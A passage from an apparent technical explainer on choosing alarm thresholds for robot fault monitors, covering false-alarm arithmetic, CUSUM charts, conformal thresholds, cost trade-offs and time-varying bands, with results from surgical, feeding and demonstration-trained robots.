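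Covering more conditions can make a monitor less sensitive. Suppose the arm from the first example carries boxes weighing 0 to 5 kg, and the monitor does not receive the weight as an input. When the arm is horizontal, the normal current ranges from 3.1 A to 7.1 A. If all weights are equally common, its standard deviation is about 1.1 A. The extra 0.8 A from the worn joint, which earlier gave a score of 8, now gives a score of about 0.7. Recording more boxes would not reduce this spread. Adding the weight as an input lets the model account for the variation, which makes the fault detectable again. The extra demonstrations in the plug task may have lowered the AUROC for a similar reason.

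Finally, the robot has to be in good working order when engineers record it. If the shoulder joint is already worn, the model will treat the extra current it draws as normal, and the monitor will not report it. Kang and colleagues recommend retraining after any legitimate change to the robot or its surroundings, and point out that this takes only new recordings of normal operation. Each retraining carries the same risk, so someone has to check that the operation in those recordings was normal.

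## Choosing a fixed threshold

Suppose a monitor checks one motor current 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If normal readings are independent and Gaussian, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits, causing about 486 false alarms an hour. The same rule works well in a factory where someone takes one measurement an hour, because a false alarm then comes about every 15 days.

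Limiting the robot to one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires raising the threshold to about 5.8 standard deviations. This increase is modest for such a large drop in false alarms because the tails of a Gaussian distribution thin out very quickly. In the worn shoulder joint example, where the typical residual was 0.1 A, the new threshold is 0.58 A, so the joint's extra 0.8 A would still raise an alarm.

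### Why real false alarm rates differ

Real robots get bumped and their joints sometimes stick, so large residuals are usually more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. If the residuals follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails, the three-sigma rule gives about 2,600 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 5.8 sigma gives 49 an hour instead of the target of one in 1,000 hours, and meeting that target takes a threshold of 13.4 sigma.

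Chebyshev's inequality lets a designer set a threshold without knowing the shape of the distribution, because at most $1/k^2$ of readings from any distribution lie $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) uses a version for several residuals at once to set the threshold of a robot arm's fault detector. However, the resulting thresholds can be too high to be useful. For one channel, a false alarm rate of 0.27% per check requires a threshold of 19 sigma, and one false alarm in 1,000 hours requires more than 13,000 sigma, which no plausible fault would reach.

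Readings taken 20 milliseconds apart also usually depend on the ones before, and *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) notes that this is inevitable at high sampling rates. This dependence makes readings outside the limit come in bursts, but it doesn't change their long-run share if the limit is correctly placed. If a burst lasts five checks on average, 486 exceedances an hour cause about 97 separate interruptions.

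Correlation between successive readings makes it harder to set the limit correctly. A one-minute recording contains 3,000 readings but perhaps only a few distinct situations, so engineers can easily underestimate the standard deviation. They can allow for the correlation in their estimate, or they can predict each reading from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors. According to the paper, these errors are harder to interpret than the original readings.

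Adding channels raises the required threshold relatively little. An arm with 130 independent Gaussian channels would exceed three sigma about 63,000 times an hour, but raising the threshold from the 5.8 sigma needed for one channel to 6.6 sigma limits the whole arm to one false alarm in 1,000 hours. With Laplace distributions, the threshold has to rise from 13.4 to 16.9 sigma. An error in the assumed shape of the tails therefore matters far more than a large number of channels.

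### Setting the threshold from nominal scores

Many monitors set the threshold for anomaly scores the same way as for raw readings, at the mean plus some number of standard deviations. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* applied this rule to its autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation from the training data, then tried different multipliers until they found an acceptable balance between missed damage and false alarms. Tuning the multiplier this way requires recordings of damaged robots, which most engineers don't have. Errors also tend to be smaller on training data than on new data, so the threshold may be too low.

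The number of standard deviations is a poor guide to the false alarm rate when the score is a squared error, because squared errors have a long upper tail. If the error is Gaussian, the squared error exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations in 2.2% of checks, which is 16 times the rate for a Gaussian score.

Another common rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration data. Grambow and colleagues did this separately for each channel. The rule doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, and its false alarm rate is easy to calculate. With 20 calibration episodes, a new normal episode has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the threshold. But if 20 independent channels each have their own threshold, a normal episode has a 62% chance of exceeding at least one. It is better to put all channels on the same scale and set one threshold for the highest score among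 them.

If the threshold is the highest score in the calibration recordings, it depends entirely on the most unusual recording. If somebody leaned on the arm during that recording, the monitor will not flag leaning later. Adding more recordings can raise the threshold but cannot lower it.

Engineers who still get too many false alarms often add a margin to the maximum, but Grambow and colleagues note that this can make the monitor less sensitive. In the shoulder example, a 20% margin raises the threshold from 4 to 4.8, so it takes 4.8 Nm of extra friction to raise an alarm instead of 4 Nm. How many false alarms the margin prevents depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate from a small calibration set.

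### Gathering evidence over several checks

The simplest alternative to raising an alarm on a single reading is to wait until several readings in a row exceed the threshold. If readings are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the three-sigma rule's false alarms from 486 an hour to 1.3, and requiring three cuts them to one every 280 hours. A large fault still raises an alarm within 0.06 seconds.

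Small faults take longer to detect. If a fault shifts the average reading by one standard deviation, it takes about 29 minutes on average for three exceedances to occur in a row. Correlation between successive checks also removes most of the benefit of requiring three exceedances. In the earlier example with bursts of five checks, if every exceedance has the same 80% chance of being followed by another, 64% of bursts last at least three checks, and the monitor raises about 62 false alarms an hour.

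The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is much better at finding small, lasting shifts. E. S. Page published it in 1954. It adds up evidence from one check to the next:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

Here $z_t$ is the signed residual divided by its standard deviation. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, so $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects downward shifts.

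Suppose early wear adds only 1 Nm of friction to the shoulder joint, shifting the residual by 0.1 A, or one standard deviation. On a healthy joint, the sum falls by 0.5 per check on average and keeps returning to zero. On the worn joint, it rises by 0.5 per check instead, so it reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten checks.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, compares this sum with a three-sigma chart and with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives the newest reading a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%. The figures are the average number of checks before an alarm:

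| Shift in the average | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 sigma | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, with fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect a three-sigma shift, so factories often run both. The chapter also describes a head start, which means starting the sum at $h/2$ after a repair. This cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift to 6.4 checks, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 checks to 430.

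At 50 checks a second, though, 465 checks take nine seconds, so a robot needs a much higher threshold. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives an approximation by Siegmund for working it out:

$$\text{average checks to an alarm} \approx \frac{2\Delta b - 1 + e^{-2\Delta b}}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

$\Delta$ is the average amount each check adds to the sum, which is −0.5 without a fault and +0.5 after a one-sigma shift. The formula covers one sum, so false alarms are twice as frequent with two. Allowing for this, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires $h \approx 17.8$. The CUSUM then detects a one-sigma shift after about 36 checks, or 0.7 seconds. A single-reading threshold with the same false alarm rate is 5.8 sigma and takes about eight hours to detect the same shift.

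That comparison assumes independent Gaussian readings, and heavy tails cause some extra false alarms. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL, strongly skewed readings made a CUSUM's false alarms 2.3 times as frequent. The increase would be larger for the three-sigma rule, which gives a false alarm every 55 checks instead of every 370 when readings follow an exponential distribution with the same skewness.

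Correlation is worse, because the readings in a burst are added to the sum as if they were independent. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8, the CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 1,000 hours gives false alarms seconds apart. A small bias in the model can also cause frequent false alarms. If a warm gearbox shifts the normal residual by 0.06 A, the sum gains 0.1 per check, and the monitor raises a false alarm after about three seconds.

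Factory engineers sometimes add rules about patterns, such as nine readings in a row on the same side of the average. At 50 checks a second, that rule alone would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds. Averaging over a longer period is usually safer. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), a paper on detecting misbehaving robots in a team, found that checking every action separately makes a false accusation more likely the longer a robot works. It therefore averages the scores of all the actions in the current task. This can also expose a robot whose actions are each only slightly odd, but a long normal period may hide a fault that starts late.

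### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction deals with heavy tails, correlation between neighbouring readings and multiple channels all at once, by treating a whole episode as a single case. Engineers record $n$ normal episodes and keep only the highest anomaly score from each:

$$M_i = \max_t s_{i,t}.$$

Suppose the maximum score is known for each of four normal episodes, and the robot then completes a fifth normal episode. If nothing distinguishes the new episode from the others, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest maximum. The new episode's maximum therefore has a 1/5 probability of exceeding all four earlier ones, whatever the distribution of the scores.

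In general, the new maximum is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking (ignoring ties). If the threshold is the calibration maximum at position $r$, counting from the lowest, a new normal episode exceeds it with a probability of $(n+1-r)/(n+1)$. To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$, engineers use the position

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $r$ is $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The "largest calibration score" rule is therefore sometimes exactly a conformal threshold.

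An alarm occurs only if the episode's maximum score exceeds the threshold, so the bound covers the whole episode, regardless of how many checks it contains or how strongly they depend on one another. Almost any score works, including a CUSUM that restarts with each episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves the bound for new episodes up to a set maximum length. The limit matters because a longer episode has more chances to exceed the threshold.

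The $n+1$ in the formula matters when data are scarce. With ten episodes and a target false alarm rate of 10%, the ordinary 90% quantile is the ninth score, which a new normal episode exceeds 18% of the time. The conformal rule uses the tenth score, which lowers the rate to 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and describes its false alarm level as approximate.

Low false alarm rates require many calibration episodes. With $n$ normal episodes, the highest available threshold is the largest calibration score, which gives a false alarm rate of $1/(n+1)$. A rate of 0.5% per episode therefore requires at least 199 normal episodes, and 0.1% requires 999. Researchers often accept much higher rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets each task's threshold at the 90% quantile of the episode maxima, so about one successful run in ten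 triggers a false alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves the same bound and calls the method simple but conservative. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms at the noisiest moment of a normal episode, so it can miss a smaller anomaly at a quieter moment.

### A test on a surgical robot

Huang and colleagues used this rule to set thresholds for their improbability score. The model calculates the score for each new camera image from four earlier images and the four commands that followed them. The robot had to pick up needles, pull back tissue, place rings over posts and insert a shunt, a small tube. The researchers used 19 successful runs per task, set $\alpha$ to 5%, and gave each camera its own threshold for each task.

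Collecting even 19 successful runs can take many attempts. In separate trials, the robot's control program picked up the needle in only 10 of 20 attempts. At that rate, 19 successes take about 38 attempts, and the 199 needed for a 0.5% false alarm rate take about 400.

The test covered 20 types of failure, including dropped needles, simulated blood on the lens, frozen camera images and movements of the wrong size. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came at or after the start of the failure.

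| Task | Wrist camera: failures detected | Wrist camera: false alarms | Fixed camera: failures detected | Fixed camera: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | 118 of 120 | 0 of 20 | 52 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring over post | 112 of 120 | 2 of 20 | 33 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Tissue retraction | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Shunt insertion | 37 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
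| All tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |

In half of the wrist camera's 14 misses, the ring was badly lined up with the post. The average delay for the failures it detected was 0.98 seconds, but detection took only 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens in simulation and 3.4 seconds for an unusual starting position in the needle task.

The researchers also calculated what the best threshold for each task would have achieved in hindsight, allowing false alarms in up to 5% of the successful test runs. The wrist camera's detection rate rose only from 95.6% to 96.9%, so 19 runs had been enough to find a good threshold. The fixed camera rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%. Its problem was the score, and no constant threshold would have fixed it. (Thresholds that varied during a run detected 87.5% of failures from the wrist camera, with no false alarms.)

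The headline figures are slightly better than the model's average results. When the researchers trained the model four times from different random starting points, the wrist camera detected an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs, close to the 5% target. That target applies to each camera separately, so if the robot stops when either camera raises an alarm, the bound on its false alarm rate is 10%. In this test, however, combining the cameras that way gave a false alarm rate of 2.5% and detected 96.2% of failures.

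### How much 19 episodes can promise

The 5% bound holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and if it happens to contain unusually calm episodes, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it.

It is easy to work out how often this happens with 19 episodes. The true false alarm rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 19 maxima falls in the top 10% of the scores that normal episodes produce. The probability of that is

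$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.135.$$

So there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate is above 10%, twice the target, and a 38% chance that it is above 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows more generally that the share of normal cases a conformal threshold passes follows a Beta distribution. The surgical robot needed a separate threshold for each of its four tasks. If each threshold has a 13.5% chance of a true rate above 10%, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the four rates is above 10%.

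Engineers can also use the Beta distribution to choose how many episodes to record, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains. To be 95% confident that the largest-score threshold has a true false alarm rate of at most 5%, they need 59 episodes instead of 19. For a rate of at most 0.5%, they need 598 instead of 199.

A small test can't show whether a particular threshold is a lucky one. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that with few test cases, the measured rate varies even more than the true one. The two false alarms in the ring task give a measured rate of 10%, twice the target. But if engineers set a threshold with 19 normal episodes and test it on 20 more, they will see two or more false alarms 26% of the time and none 49% of the time, even when every assumption holds.

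Ward and colleagues had only seven normal runs to set the threshold for their data-centre robot, and the lowest false-alarm rate that seven runs can guarantee is 12.5%. The share of normal runs that their monitor passed varied across divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. They attribute this variation to the small number of runs. That seems right, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points when a threshold is set at the largest of seven scores and tested on seven more runs.

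### When calibration episodes stop being typical

The ranking argument requires the calibration episodes and the new episode to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Readings within an episode are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before. Complete episodes are more likely to be exchangeable, which is another reason to use one maximum per episode.

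Even complete episodes are not exchangeable if the robot or its surroundings have changed since calibration. Ward and colleagues list wear, sensor drift, changed surroundings and different operator behaviour as causes. An arm whose joints have stiffened has larger residuals, so its new maxima tend to rank above those from calibration.

A small shift in the scores is enough to invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the episode maxima are Gaussian and the threshold gives false alarms in 5% of normal episodes. If harmless ageing raises the maxima by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26%, and with two standard deviations it reaches 64%. Operators will notice the extra alarms, but a change that lowers the scores is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alarms, and faults have to be larger to trigger one.

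More calibration episodes from the same period don't help, because they only describe the old conditions more precisely. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the Beta distribution may not hold when conditions shift or the data depend on one another. Nineteen runs from one morning, with the same operator and batch of boxes, may amount to far fewer than 19 independent examples. It is better to record on different days, at different temperatures and with different operators, and to recalibrate after repairs.

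### Weighing misses against false stops

None of these methods determines what the false alarm rate should be. That depends on what a false stop costs compared with a missed anomaly. If a share $p$ of episodes is anomalous, the expected cost per episode is

$$C = (1-p)\,F\,c_{\text{stop}} + p\,(1-D)\,c_{\text{miss}},$$

where $F$ is the false alarm rate per normal episode, $D$ the detection rate, $c_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a false stop and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra detections save more than the extra false stops cost.

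Suppose one episode in 1,000 is anomalous and a false stop costs \$20 in lost production. An engineer can choose between three thresholds, with invented but plausible error rates. The table gives the approximate cost per 1,000 episodes, ignoring the cost of stopping for a real anomaly:

| Threshold | False alarms, per normal episode | Anomalies detected | A miss costs \$500 | A miss costs \$5,000 | A miss costs \$50,000 |
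|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 95% | \$1,025 | \$1,250 | \$3,500 |
| Medium | 1% | 90% | \$250 | \$700 | \$5,200 |
| High | 0.1% | 70% | \$170 | \$1,520 | \$15,020 |
| No monitor | – | – | \$500 | \$5,000 | \$50,000 |

Each threshold is the cheapest in one column. When a miss costs only \$500, the low threshold is worse than no monitor, because it causes about 50 false stops for every anomaly. The 5% false alarm rate that researchers often choose by convention makes sense here only if a miss is very expensive.

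Factory engineers have methods for making this choice. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) bases a chart's settings on both costs and average times to an alarm. In robotics, the time lost to a stop depends heavily on what the robot does next. The arm in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) waits one second after a collision and continues if the contact has ended. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) also uses one-second stops in simulation, but adds five seconds to the time of each run in which the robot detects a collision. A stop that lasts until a technician arrives takes far longer, which justifies a higher threshold.

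The detection rate is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it requires examples of real faults. The share of anomalous episodes is often a guess too. Rough estimates may still be good enough, since the best threshold in the table changes only when the cost of a miss changes several-fold. The chosen threshold may also have a false alarm rate too low to guarantee with the available calibration data. For example, conformal prediction needs at least 999 normal episodes to guarantee the high threshold's 0.1% rate.

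## Thresholds that follow the stage of the task

Anomaly scores rise and fall during a normal task. While a robot arm carries a plug through the air, a good model can predict its motor currents closely. When the plug touches the socket, a misalignment of less than a millimetre changes the forces, so the prediction errors grow even if the insertion is going well. A constant threshold has to be above these normal peaks, so it is far above the scores in the rest of the task.

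A task-dependent threshold is lower in quiet stages of the task and higher in busy ones. Unlike a self-updating threshold, it follows a rule that stays fixed while the robot works. Engineers learn this rule from nominal data before deployment.

### An example with two stages

Suppose a normal episode consists of free motion followed by an insertion. The highest score in free motion averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score during the insertion averages 8, with a standard deviation of 1. These two maximums are Gaussian and independent. A fault adds 3 to the score in whichever stage it occurs.

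| Threshold | False alarms, per normal episode | Fault detected in free motion | Fault detected during insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 throughout | 4.5% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 throughout | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 3 in free motion, 10 during insertion | 4.5% | 100% | 84% |

The constant threshold of 9.7 misses the fault in free motion, where the faulty score is only about 5. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches the fault but also stops almost every normal insertion. Separate thresholds for free motion and insertion catch it without extra false alarms. However, the detection rate during insertion is slightly lower, because half of the permitted false alarms now occur in free motion.

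### A robot that feeds people

In the 1990s, Visinsky and colleagues varied the alarm threshold with a robot's pose and motion. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, learned the threshold from recordings instead. Their PR2 robot scooped up food and brought it to a person's mouth. A 2016 monitor from the same group had already varied its threshold during a task, using a simpler statistical model. The 2017 version used a neural network to estimate how far the feeding had progressed.

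The network is a variational autoencoder with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information forward from earlier readings. Twenty times a second, it receives 17 signals: the loudness, three components of the force on the spoon, the torques of seven joints, and the three-dimensional positions of the spoon and the mouth. The encoder compresses them into three numbers, the state $\mathbf{z}$. The decoder uses this state to produce a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each signal.

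The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the actual readings $x_i$ are less probable under the decoder's description:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2)\right].$$

The first term measures each error relative to its expected size. If the decoder estimates the standard deviations correctly, this term averages 1 per signal in every stage. The second term grows when the decoder predicts larger standard deviations. If every $\sigma_i$ doubles when the spoon reaches the mouth, the score for normal readings rises by $17 \ln 2 \approx 11.8$. With this score, even a perfectly accurate model needs a threshold that changes with the task.

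During training, the researchers added noise to the readings and had the network reconstruct the clean versions, which discourages it from simply copying its input. They also encouraged the state to move steadily from a starting point to an end point as the feeding progressed, which made $\mathbf{z}$ more likely to carry information about the stage.

They then ran the trained network on normal feedings that they had held back and recorded the state and score at each moment. Support vector regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, gave them a function $f$ that predicts the normal score from the state. The threshold is

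$$\eta = f(\mathbf{z}) + c,$$

where $c$ is a margin that stays the same in every stage. In the two-stage example, a margin of 1.7 above the average peak would give limits of 3.7 and 9.7. These would detect more than 99% of faults in free motion and 90% during insertion, again with a false alarm rate of 4.5% per episode. A constant margin works less well if normal scores become much more scattered in one stage than in another.

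The data came from 1,555 feedings with 24 able-bodied people. The researchers used 1,203 normal feedings, with various foods and utensils, only to give the network a good starting point. The test used the other 352, in which eight people ate yogurt. Of these, 192 were normal and 160 contained one of 12 types of anomaly, such as a collision with the spoon, a covered face, a loud noise or a frozen system. The participants staged many of the anomalies after watching instruction videos.

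For each person, Park and colleagues trained the monitor on the other seven people's feedings and tested it on that person's. They compared it with five baselines, using either all 17 signals or four features that they had designed by hand:

| Monitor | AUROC, 4 features | AUROC, 17 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Boundary around normal readings (one-class SVM) | 0.743 | 0.738 |
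| The group's earlier model, varying threshold | 0.812 | training failed |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| LSTM variational autoencoder, varying threshold | 0.856 | 0.871 |

The full result with 17 signals was an AUROC of 0.8710. The researchers also ran the same network with a fixed threshold, and the varying threshold detected more anomalies at the same false alarm rate. They show this comparison only as a pair of curves and give no AUROC for the fixed threshold, so it is unclear how much of the lead over the baselines came from the threshold and how much from the better network.

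### A band around the normal scores

The margin $c$ controls sensitivity, but it does not come with a bound on false alarms. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed a form of conformal prediction for whole curves that provides one. Robotics researchers use it to build a threshold that changes with the time since the start of the episode:

1. Record normal episodes that the monitor did not see in training, and calculate the anomaly score at every time step. Divide the episodes into two groups, A and B.
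2. Average the scores of group A at each time step. This gives the mean curve $\mu_t$.
3. Choose a shape $w_t$ for the band, using group A only. A constant shape gives the same margin at every moment. Alternatively, $w_t$ can be the largest deviation from the mean at that moment, which makes the band wider where normal episodes differ more.
4. For each episode $j$ in group B, find the largest deviation above the mean curve over the whole episode, measured in units of $w_t$:

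$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t}-\mu_t}{w_t}.$$

5. Sort these deviations. If group B has $m$ episodes and $\alpha$ is the permitted false alarm rate per episode, take the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $h$.
6. Set the threshold at each time step to $\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$.

Suppose the mean curve is at 2 in free motion and 8 during insertion, and $w_t$ is 0.5 and 1 in those stages, respectively. Group B has 19 episodes and $\alpha$ is 5%, so $h$ is the largest of the 19 deviations. It comes from an episode in which the score reached 3.2 in free motion, so $h = (3.2-2)/0.5 = 2.4$. The threshold is then 3.2 in free motion and $8 + 2.4 \times 1 = 10.4$ during insertion.

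Step 4 turns each episode into a single number, so the ranking argument behind the constant conformal threshold applies here too. A new normal episode crosses the band at any point with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Diquigiovanni and colleagues also give the exact probability when there are no ties:

$$\frac{\lfloor (m+1)\alpha \rfloor}{m+1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $\alpha = 5\%$, 19 episodes give exactly 5% and 30 episodes give 3.2%. With fewer than 19, the formula gives zero, because the band has to be infinitely wide and the monitor never raises an alarm. The varying threshold therefore needs as many episodes in group B as a constant threshold needs in total, and group A comes on top.

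The bound holds only if the new episode is exchangeable with those in group B. The mean curve and the shape must also come from episodes outside group B. The formulas in *Foresight* break this second condition by using the same calibration episodes for the mean, the shape and the width. Those episodes helped to determine the mean, so they tend to be closer to it than a new episode would be. This makes the band somewhat too narrow, though the effect shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

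### Tests on robots that learned from demonstrations

Most recent work on the band involves robots whose control program, called a policy, is a neural network trained on human demonstrations. These policies turn camera images and joint readings into short plans of movement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) use the band to monitor policies that also take instructions in words. *FailureSpot* calibrates the band on some tasks and tests it on others, where the bound on false alarms does not strictly apply. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a constant threshold for each task.

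Two papers from 2025 compare the options directly. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined the band with eight anomaly scores in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their best score came from a network that learned to turn the images and joint states of successful runs into numbers that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which tend to be far from zero when an observation is unfamiliar.

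The simulated tasks were to place a nut on a peg, drop a can in a bin, pass a hammer between two arms and assemble a frame for hanging tools. In some runs, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and wipe up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those figures use whichever score worked best in each test. An engineer has to choose a score in advance, so accuracy would probably be lower in practice.

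The comparison of thresholds used an older score called STAC, which measures how much each new plan disagrees with the previous one. STAC normally adds up the disagreements during an episode and compares the total with a constant threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced that threshold with a band. In the table, accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs passed, and times are in control steps:

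| Task | Average successful run | Accuracy, constant | Accuracy, band | Time of alarm, constant | Time of alarm, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 151 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 352 | 119 |
| Nut on peg, camera moved | 195 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 373 | 118 |
| Hammer | 469 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 655 | 313 |
| Hammer, camera moved | 484 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 638 | 241 |
| Tool frame | 480 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 662 | 295 |
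| Tool frame, camera moved | 505 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 675 | 304 |
| Can | 116 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 384 | 306 |
| Can, camera moved | 116 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 386 | 208 |

The band was faster than the constant threshold in every test. With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after a successful run would have finished. Late alarms are expected with a running total, because normal totals also grow throughout the episode and the threshold has to be above their final values. But the band improved accuracy in only five of the eight tests, and average accuracy over all eight was 0.43 with either threshold. The paper defines the time of alarm as an average over test runs, so early false alarms may account for some of the gain in speed.

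On the real robot, bands calibrated under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly all successful runs when the researchers crumpled the towel before the folding task or used a new green one for the spill. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so their high scores were partly justified. Calibrating with successful runs from the new conditions reduced the problem, but few such runs were available. The researchers aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%, which requires at least 19 episodes in group B, but five of their eight bands used fewer. The smallest group had 12 episodes, which can guarantee a rate no lower than 7.7%.

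*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes FIPER, a monitor designed to raise an alarm before the task fails. It combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images and joint readings are. To compute it, the researchers use only successful runs to train one network to imitate another with fixed random weights. The two networks give similar outputs for familiar observations and usually different outputs for new ones.

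The second score measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. At each step, the policy produces dozens of possible plans, and the monitor divides the space of possible hand positions into cells. If a share $p_k$ of the plans puts the hand in cell $k$ at a given moment, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

The score adds up the entropy at every moment in the plan. Suppose half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right. Their positions are far apart, but the entropy at that moment is only 1 because the plans fall into two cells. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4. If the score were based only on the spread between positions, a choice between two good routes would look like confusion.

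FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They compared a constant conformal threshold, a conformal band, and a separate limit for each time step, set from the normal scores at that step alone. The last method does not bound the false alarm rate over a whole episode.

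| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms, per successful episode | Average time of alarm, as a share of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band, conformal | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Each step separately | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Here the band detected clearly more failures than the constant threshold, with slightly more false alarms and a similar delay. Setting the threshold separately for each step detected the most failures and gave the earliest warnings, but it would stop more than a third of successful episodes. That could be acceptable for a surgical assistant, but in a warehouse someone would have to check every false alarm.

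Both conformal thresholds produced more false alarms than their targets allowed, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The researchers note that the bound on false alarms holds only under conditions like those during calibration, and many of the test episodes had different block sizes, rope positions or other changes. They had also used the same successful runs to train the monitor and set its thresholds. For the real tasks, they had only ten such runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%.

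The band's advantage depended on the rest of the monitor. When the researchers let either score alone raise the alarm, the band gave false alarms in 82% of successful episodes, compared with 57% for the constant threshold. They also looked for the best threshold for each of seven monitors, using a measure that rewards early detection. The band was not the best choice for any of them, as four did best with the constant threshold and three with separate limits for each step.

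With the wrist camera of Huang and colleagues' surgical robot, varying thresholds again avoided false alarms but detected fewer failures than constant ones. Before choosing between the two types, engineers can plot the scores from their calibration episodes. A varying threshold is most likely to help if the scores rise and fall by a large amount at about the same times in every episode.

### An approximate guarantee

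*Robot-WATCHDOG*, from October 2026, applies the band to the movements of objects. Its monitor tracks the gripper and each object in the camera images. The more successful of its two scores measures how far each object is from the nearest path that such an object took in the demonstrations. It also compares how the objects move relative to one another. The monitor can therefore detect a misplaced cup even when the arm has moved normally.

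The paper reports results as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. The score reached 0.68 on an existing collection of recordings and 0.64 on a new one, while the best competing methods reached 0.22 and 0.33. However, these results are averages over permitted false alarm rates of 80% to 95% per episode, which would be impractical for a robot that stops at every alarm. The score did best at rates between 5% and 15%.

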